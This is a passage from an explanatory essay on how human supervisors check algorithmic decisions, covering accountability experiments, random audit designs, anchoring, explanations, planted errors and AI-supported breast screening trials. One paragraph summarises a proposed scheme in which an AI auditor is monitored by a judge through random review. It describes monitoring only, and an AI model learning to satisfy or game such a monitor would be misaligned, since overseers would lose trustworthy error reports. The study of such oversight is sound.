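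An earlier experiment shows that the audience's views matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose views they didn't know. People who knew the listener's views shifted their own opinions towards those views. Those who didn't know tended to consider several sides of the issue and prepare for objections. But when people committed to an opinion before writing down their thoughts, accountability led them to spend their effort on defending it.

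A supervisor usually has a fair idea of what the people she answers to think. If her manager bought the algorithm and praised its accuracy, the safe choice is to agree with its recommendation, which she sees before she examines the case. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half of them heard that a supervisor had already rated it negatively. Those who heard this and had to account for their ratings gave harsher and less accurate ones.

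The people supervisors answer to don't always favour the algorithm, though. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers may expect these people to value an algorithm's objectivity, but that a high though imperfect accuracy rate may instead draw attention to its errors. After the Dutch benefits scandal, a civil servant might have expected more trouble for trusting an algorithm than for ignoring it.

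Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish between answering for the process and answering for the outcome. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss this distinction for intelligence analysts, whose sound forecasts can also turn out wrong. Judging people by outcomes they can't control may encourage them to stay close to the consensus, since an employer can't easily fire everyone. For a police officer with a risk score, the algorithm's rating serves as the consensus. If he answers only for what happens to the woman, checking carefully can't fully protect him, because she may be attacked even if her low rating was correct.

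Process accountability can also fail by becoming a formality. An officer who must show that he considered the evidence may learn which sentences satisfy the reviewer. Tetlock and Mellers therefore see a case for combining process and outcome accountability, so that results expose procedures that look rigorous but don't work.

These distinctions lead to different predictions for supervisors:

| What the supervisor expects | Likely response |
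|---|---|
| A manager who trusts the algorithm will ask about overrides | She agrees with the algorithm |
| A reviewer with unknown views may ask how she reached any decision | She checks the evidence and looks for objections |
| Someone will ask questions only if a case ends badly | She chooses whatever will be easiest to defend |
| Nothing, until she learns of a review after deciding | She looks for reasons why she was right |

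Even accountability that makes people think carefully may not improve their decisions. Tetlock and Mellers point out that accountable people may become more willing to make one kind of error to avoid another. Suppose a review programme raises a supervisor's detection rate from 40% to 60% and her false override rate from 2% to 5%. In 1,000 cases from a 95% accurate algorithm, she corrects 10 more errors but wrongly overrides about 28 more correct outputs.

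Supervisors can also put their extra effort into the wrong evidence. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen argue that process accountability may help only in tasks where people have to weigh and combine all the information. Assessing a child welfare report may be such a task, but if one letter in the file settles a benefits claim, a supervisor who tries to give weight to everything could reject the right answer. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

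### Job applicants with the wrong scores

Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability in the form of a paragraph of instructions, which an employer could introduce immediately. Their 93 participants, nearly all students, imagined they were human resources professionals. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

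Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read an explanation of how the AI worked, which said that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

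| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on applicants' chatbot interviews, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

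The warning increased some kinds of checking. Four of the 18 comparisons with the basic group, which covered time, clicks and pages, showed a significant increase, but the warned group spent less time on the applicants' overview pages for the first job. Participants who had read the warning also thought more highly of their own decisions, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants. Showing an overall percentage instead of separate ratings for education, abilities and personality changed only how long people stayed on the first page.

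Participants who checked more tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49 for the pages that exposed the errors. This doesn't prove that checking caused the better choices, since keen participants may both check more and choose better. The task was also easy. Every group averaged more than four right choices out of five, so no instruction could have raised the scores much.

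Participants who read the responsibility instruction were more likely to say that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for the basic group), but they didn't check significantly more. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, because the data are compatible with anything from four fewer detailed pages to eight more.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility improves performance when it concerns the process rather than the outcome. This only partly explains their result, since participants expected questions about their reasoning. They also suggest that everyone in an experiment expects the researchers to judge them, so the basic group may have felt accountable too. A printed paragraph about the law may also be too weak a threat, since an order to check gives people little reason to do so if nobody will find out.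 In one of Skitka's flight experiments, students told that they must verify the aid's instructions followed about as many wrong ones as students told only that they could.

### Two ways to audit the same caseload

An employer can audit decisions to find out whether answerable supervisors check more carefully. If it asks supervisors for reasons only when they override the algorithm, its auditors will tend to look at overrides too. It can instead audit a random sample of all decisions, including those where the supervisor agreed with the algorithm.

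Suppose a benefits officer handles 1,000 yes-or-no claims with an algorithm that is 95% accurate. She overrides it 30 times, and 20 of these overrides are right, so she leaves 30 of the algorithm's 50 errors in place and adds 10 of her own. An auditor who can always tell the right answer has time to review 30 files.

| | Audit of all 30 overrides | Random audit of 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides exposed, on average | 10 | 0.3 |
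| Missed errors exposed, on average | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a given wrong override comes to light | 100% | 3% |
| Chance that a given missed error comes to light | 0% | 3% |

Although the first rule seems to make better use of the auditor's time because the auditor finds more mistakes, the officer can avoid all of those findings by approving everything. The total number of errors then rises from 40 to 50, while the auditor finds none. In the blame model, she now faces no penalty for following a wrong output, so she has no selfish reason to override an output, even one she knows is wrong.

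The random audit is equally likely to catch a supervisor who wrongly overrides the algorithm and one who wrongly agrees with it. If she gets the same blame and has to give the same explanation for either mistake, she is better off overriding whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. Adding a few agreements to the existing audit would not achieve this. If auditors review every override but only 10% of agreements, she is better off overriding only when she is at least 91% sure that the algorithm is wrong.

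The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that over-reliance on AI advice stems from badly designed incentives as well as human failings.

However, equal risk gives the officer little reason to look for errors. Suppose, as before, that checking a claim takes effort she values at 10 cents and catches 60% of errors. If auditors review 3% of decisions and penalise only wrong ones, the penalty per exposed error must be at least $111 to make checking worth her effort when the algorithm is 95% accurate, and $556 when it is 99% accurate. The random audit therefore removes the reward for agreeing, but the incentive to check still weakens as the algorithm improves.

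This calculation changes if the officer must answer for the process. If the auditor asks what she did to check the claim, and penalises her for not checking even when the output was right, a penalty of $3.33 is enough to make checking worthwhile at any level of accuracy. The auditor would need evidence that she actually checked, because an officer can open a document without reading it.

The auditor also has to assess each file before seeing the algorithm's output. Otherwise he may defer to the algorithm himself, and the officer will know what answer he expects. Sometimes the auditor can't know the right answer, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and can judge only the quality of the decision.

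No published experiment seems to have tested the random audit on human supervisors of an algorithm. The closest proposal, in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), models an AI auditor that flags suspicious answers from another AI system for an expensive judge to review. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability, and the auditor receives a penalty for any error this exposes, so it can't avoid penalties by flagging nothing. The auditor learns to satisfy the judge, which may not be the same as finding every error, because the judge can be wrong.

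Even the first rule may not do harm in practice, because a similar rule in a study by Aschauer and colleagues made no clear difference to how much managers adjusted an AI system's forecast. Researchers could test the two audits directly by randomly assigning supervisors to one or the other, planting wrong outputs in their caseloads, and comparing how often each group catches the errors and how often it overrides correct outputs over several months.

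## Which changes make human checking more effective?

An organisation can change what supervisors see, when they see it and which cases reach them. In experiments, some of these changes help people notice an algorithm's errors, but often improve their final decisions by less. The best field evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where an algorithm decides how many radiologists look at each image.

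### Judging before seeing the output

A supervisor who had to record her own judgement before seeing the algorithm's rating would already have examined the evidence, and might notice when the rating contradicted it. Officials usually see the rating first and then confirm or change it, as prison staff in Catalonia do with RisCanvi, an algorithm that estimates whether inmates will reoffend. The staff disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), who report these figures in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, suspect anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust it too little.

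The researchers tested this on 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. The statements in each case pointed to either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their verdict first. Everyone could answer high, medium or low.

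| In the case the AI got wrong | AI rating first (76 people) | Own verdict first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own verdict | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who judged first gave much better verdicts, but lost most of their advantage after seeing the AI's rating, when the number who were right fell from 49 to 32 out of 74. The remaining difference between the groups (43.2% against 34.2% correct) could easily be chance. Few people fully adopted the AI's answer, but 32 ended up at "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. That isn't always a bad response, since disagreement from a fairly reliable system is some reason to be less sure, and in a real office the person could ask a colleague.

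A second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers used clearer statements and nine cases, three of which the AI rated wrongly. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who saw it first. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But when people then confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, hardly more than the 29.5% in the other group.

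Other experiments are more favourable to having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who decided before they saw a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less, though they still sometimes did. Participants in that study gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so staff may resist them. In Green and Chen's experiment on predictions about defendants, asking for an estimate both before and after showing the algorithm's prediction worked better than the other ways of presenting it, but people still predicted less well than the algorithm alone.

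Judging first can also make people stubborn. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had participants predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them predictions from a program that was right 68% of the time. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Such a supervisor will resist the algorithm's errors but also keep her own errors that it could have corrected.

The main drawback is the time this takes. The supervisor has to work through every file as if there were no algorithm, which removes most of the saving that led the organisation to buy one. A police force could probably do this for the most serious cases, but a benefits agency could hardly do it for 100,000 claims.

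Agudo and colleagues suggest a different order, in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and someone else settles any disagreement. German breast screening is similar. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, the case goes to a joint meeting to decide whether to call the woman back for tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied this screening when radiologists could also use AI software. The radiologist reads the images first. If she finds nothing but the software rates them as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider.

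Among 260,739 women screened with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected slightly more than half of them. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, with no increase in the number of women called back. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

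With the alert, the algorithm checks the person, which reverses the usual arrangement. After forming her own opinion, the radiologist only has to reconsider a marked place in one image, rather than find rare errors in a long run of correct outputs.

### Explaining the output

An explanation should help a supervisor see when an output rests on a mistake. If a fraud flag depends on a mistyped address, a list of the reasons for the flag may expose the error. But if the facts are right and the prediction is wrong, the reasons will look as sensible as those for a correct output, and they may persuade the supervisor to accept the prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right.

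Researchers have often blamed such failures on users who lack the motivation or knowledge to read an explanation, or on explanations that are too complicated. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, *Decision Support Systems*, June 2026) proposes that explanations can do harm even when people read and understand them. A system that shows its reasons looks competent and more like a decision-maker that can bear responsibility for the result. Both impressions could make a person check less.

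Researchers asked 200 people to decide whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI system. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing. On average, each participant changed about one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

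Participants who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, finding the AI more transparent was associated overall with following more wrong advice (a coefficient of 0.17). People who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and attributed more responsibility for the outcome to it, and these two factors together were associated with following more wrong advice (0.43). With both held constant, people who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice (−0.26).

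This is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and seeing one correlated only weakly (0.105) with following wrong advice, which could be chance in a group of this size. The other links compare people by their answers to a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just followed the AI several times may have called it clear and competent to justify doing so.

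Matschak and colleagues recommend that users record their own judgement before they see an explanation, that the system warn them when an explanation may be imprecise, and that users justify adopting the system's answer. Their experiment didn't test these safeguards, and the Spanish verdicts give some reason to doubt that recording a judgement first helps. Feedback may matter more, as it seemed to in the experiments Berger and colleagues reviewed. Matschak's participants received no feedback.

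An algorithm's explanations seem most useful when they list facts that the supervisor can compare with the file or with what the person in front of her says. But reading explanations takes time that she could spend reading the evidence itself.

### Planting known errors

Airport security staff search for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert, X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, which is called threat image projection. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and then learns whether it was planted. This gives her practice and feedback she would rarely get from real luggage, and lets the airport measure how many planted threats she catches.

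The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, whose 2005 experiment showed that people miss rare targets, later tested ways to reduce these errors. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), he and his colleagues report that several attempts failed. A short burst of practice did help when targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, and they kept finding more of the rare targets afterwards. In 2013 the group reported similar results for 125 newly trained American airport officers. The officers missed more threats when threats were rare, and did better on rare threats after a session in which half of the bags contained one.

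These studies put all the practice into one session, whereas airports spread planted images over a shift, so the studies support threat image projection only indirectly. In the 2007 experiments, when targets were rare, people were less willing to report one but no worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Planted errors may therefore make a supervisor more willing to override any output, including correct ones. Suppose an algorithm is 99% accurate and planted errors raise the supervisor's detection rate from 20% to 60%. In 1,000 cases she catches four more errors, but the gain disappears if she also wrongly overrides four more of the 990 correct outputs.

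Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people use an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated control room. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but the researchers concluded that such training might not be enough to prevent complacency.

Planted errors may be more valuable for measuring supervision than for improving it. Suppose an agency adds 50 invented files with wrong outputs to 1,000 real ones from a 99% accurate algorithm. The share of wrong outputs rises from 1% to almost 6%. If the supervisor catches 30 of the 50, the agency can estimate that she detects about 60% of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points. The real files alone wouldn't give this estimate, because they contain only about ten errors and the agency doesn't know which files have them. Anthropic's planted dangerous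 command gave a similarly direct measure of supervision.

The supervisor in this example has 5% more files to read, and the agency must make sure no planted decision takes effect. The agency also has to invent errors that resemble the real ones. If it plants only mistyped dates, supervisors will get better at finding them but may still miss an algorithm's mistakes with foreign employment records.

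### Letting the algorithm decide which cases need people

The Swedish trial changed how radiologists divide their attention. In standard screening there, as in Germany, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious places, but only after the radiologist had read the images without the marks. Radiologists were told to call back the women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

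About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. The main results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women comes from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
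| Share of women without cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Radiologists found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the new method wasn't much worse on this measure, and it did. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings, so some of the extra cancers might have been safe to leave until the next screening, or might never have caused harm. However, radiologists also found a larger share of the invasive cancers, which are generally more dangerous.

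This design avoids part of the performance paradox because nobody's job is to approve the algorithm's decisions. The algorithm sorts the images, and a radiologist still reads every one. When the algorithm improves, radiologists can spend more of their time where it is useful. In an ordinary approval system, the supervisor would instead have more correct outputs to check.

The sorting also reduces the problem of rarity. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, radiologists found cancer in about one in 18 mammograms in the top group, compared with about one in 1,200 in the others. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish team advocates AI risk assessment for breast screening* reports that the researchers hypothesised that radiologists who know how common cancer is in a group will raise fewer false alarms on low-risk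 images and miss fewer cancers. The trial can't confirm this, because it introduced the scores, the marks and the new division of labour together.

The paradox remains in the low-risk group. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 has good reason to expect no cancer, and no second reader will correct her if the score is wrong. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on those without a label. The mammograms labelled normal may have been easier to read, but radiologists would also read faster if they relied on the label.

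Even careful reading finds very few cancers in mammograms that the German software labelled normal. Radiologists read 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group, and their suspicions led to tests for 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. At an average of 39 seconds per mammogram, they spent at least 84 hours reading for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal images, radiologists using the software would still have found 16.7% more cancers than those without it, and called back 15% fewer women. The 20 women would have been diagnosed later. A radiologist reading one image can't tell whether those hours would save more lives elsewhere, because that depends on the whole screening programme.

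Another option is to hide the algorithm's result from the people who read the images, so that they can't defer to it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any image that the AI scored above a set risk level went to the joint meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In the same trial, one radiologist and the AI together detected about as many cancers as two radiologists.

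People don't necessarily divide their attention well without such a system. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on areas where they knew the AI was weak. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that overseers need to know where an algorithm tends to fail.

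A welfare agency could apply the same idea. Suppose its 95% accurate algorithm handles 1,000 claims, and 35 of its 50 errors fall among the 200 claims it is least certain about. An officer with 50 hours could spend three minutes on every claim or 15 minutes on each of those 200. More than one in six of the 200 outputs is wrong, so her detection rate has to be only about five times her false override rate for the review to improve accuracy, compared with 19 times if she reviews every claim.

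Nobody would then check the other 800 claims, which contain 15 errors that the algorithm made with high confidence. A random sample of 40 would contain fewer than one of these errors on average. The agency could therefore use sampling to detect a sudden collapse in accuracy, but it wouldn't help many individual claimants.

### Checking the system instead of the case

Someone has to decide whether the sorting still works, and a supervisor with one file can't. Maxwell's slides end with recommendations for organising human control as a whole:

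1. Distinguish the purposes of human control, and choose a suitable form of control and measure of success for each.
2. Separate tasks and responsibilities, both between the human and the machine and between the different teams that exercise control.
3. Test the human and the machine together against the measures chosen for each purpose.

In a benefits agency, these recommendations might lead to the following arrangement:

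| Purpose | Who does it | What the agency measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Auditors who compare many cases | Detection rate and false override rate, estimated with planted errors |
| A fair procedure | An officer who hears claimants | Whether claimants can add facts, and whether new facts change decisions |
| Responsibility | A named manager | Whether she can justify the decision and the use of the algorithm |

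The separation prevents an agency from using one signature as proof of all three. An officer may give every claimant a fair hearing and still miss most of the algorithm's errors, and Maxwell's approach would reveal both facts. The approach also costs more than employing one supervisor, and each team may assume that another has noticed a problem, so the named manager needs the results from all of them.

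Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it. He doubts that training and better design can fully fix human oversight, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and judging an algorithm's prediction is often harder than making one's own.

The agency first has to show that the algorithm is acceptable. Some uses should be prohibited however accurate the algorithm is, and Green includes police face recognition among these. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires rigorous testing, transparency and higher standards when more is at stake.

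| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm may help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm may help where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must then show that they can do so. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople to find problems and possible remedies, followed by laboratory tests with the staff who will do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the staff, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Under this rule, Spain would have had to find out whether police officers can recognise when a rating is too low before relying on them to do so.

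Finally, the public or its representatives decide. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. They must publish a report on how they will use and govern it, and discuss it at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes adapting the US procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them. If the algorithm later does harm, attention should turn to the leaders who adopted it as well as the officer who clicked "approve".

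The burden of proof falls only on the new system. This is a problem if caseworkers make many mistakes, because those mistakes continue through every year of testing and consultation. Green correctly replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its work in other ways, but it may not do so. A fairer rule would require the agency to measure its staff's current errors in the same tests, so that the council can see how much harm delay causes. Laboratory results may also be too optimistic, since staff are likely to check more when they know researchers are watching. As Green concedes, nobody has yet worked out how to make public participation in such decisions robust.

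Newer frameworks describe supervisors' roles in more detail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation appoints and trains people. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, a supervisor who corrects many trivial errors but misses the dangerous ones is failing, even if her detection rate is high. If a hospital uses software to detect bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist might correct individual results, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy. The paper divides oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the algorithm's general performance, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

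In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human-machine arrangements by how much the person can change the result. For example, a navigation system might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver step by step. They argue that the last arrangement has the most potential for safety and makes the process easier to understand, but also makes responsibility harder to assign because the human and machine contributions are hard to separate.

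Chiodo and colleagues prefer more human involvement, which is in tension with the experiments in which people made a better algorithm's answers worse. They say that they care about preventing harm, not about average performance, so their preference can be compatible with those results, but an organisation would have to show that its people do prevent the serious failures. Their list of what can go wrong is useful whichever arrangement the organisation chooses. Failures can start in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws, and warning staff about automation bias addresses only one of these sources.

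### Why individual review still matters

Many people defend individual review for reasons other than the number of errors it catches. An algorithm applies rules fixed in advance, which may not fit a person's circumstances. Green describes one view that justice therefore requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research finding that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones, and being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Maxwell's slides also include the "reversibility of roles", the idea that whoever judges us should be someone who could also stand in our place.

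The right to contest a decision also depends on individual review. A claimant needs to know that a decision was made, see the reasons for it, and make her case to someone who can change it. An audit doesn't give her that opportunity. If auditors discover a year later that the algorithm mishandles foreign employment records, the agency can correct it for future claimants, but too late to help her when she needed the money.

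These arguments don't justify a nominal check like the one in the SCHUFA case. Green also accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. Some people would get a worse decision from a person than from an accurate algorithm, and they may care more about the result than about whether a person made it.

A hearing can also help catch errors, because the claimant may bring facts that the algorithm never had. But it helps only those who complain. A woman wrongly rated low-risk by VioGén may not know there is anything to contest, and a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford is unlikely to appeal. People who can't read the letter or pay a lawyer won't appeal either. The agency therefore still needs audits to find the errors nobody reports.

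The officer who hears an appeal should do more than review the algorithm's output again. She could listen to the claimant, examine the documents and write down her decision without seeing the algorithm's. If the two decisions differed, a colleague rather than the officer could settle the matter, because many of the Spanish participants abandoned a correct verdict once they saw the AI's rating. This would take perhaps an hour per case, which is far too long for 100,000 claims a year but realistic for the small share of claimants who appeal.
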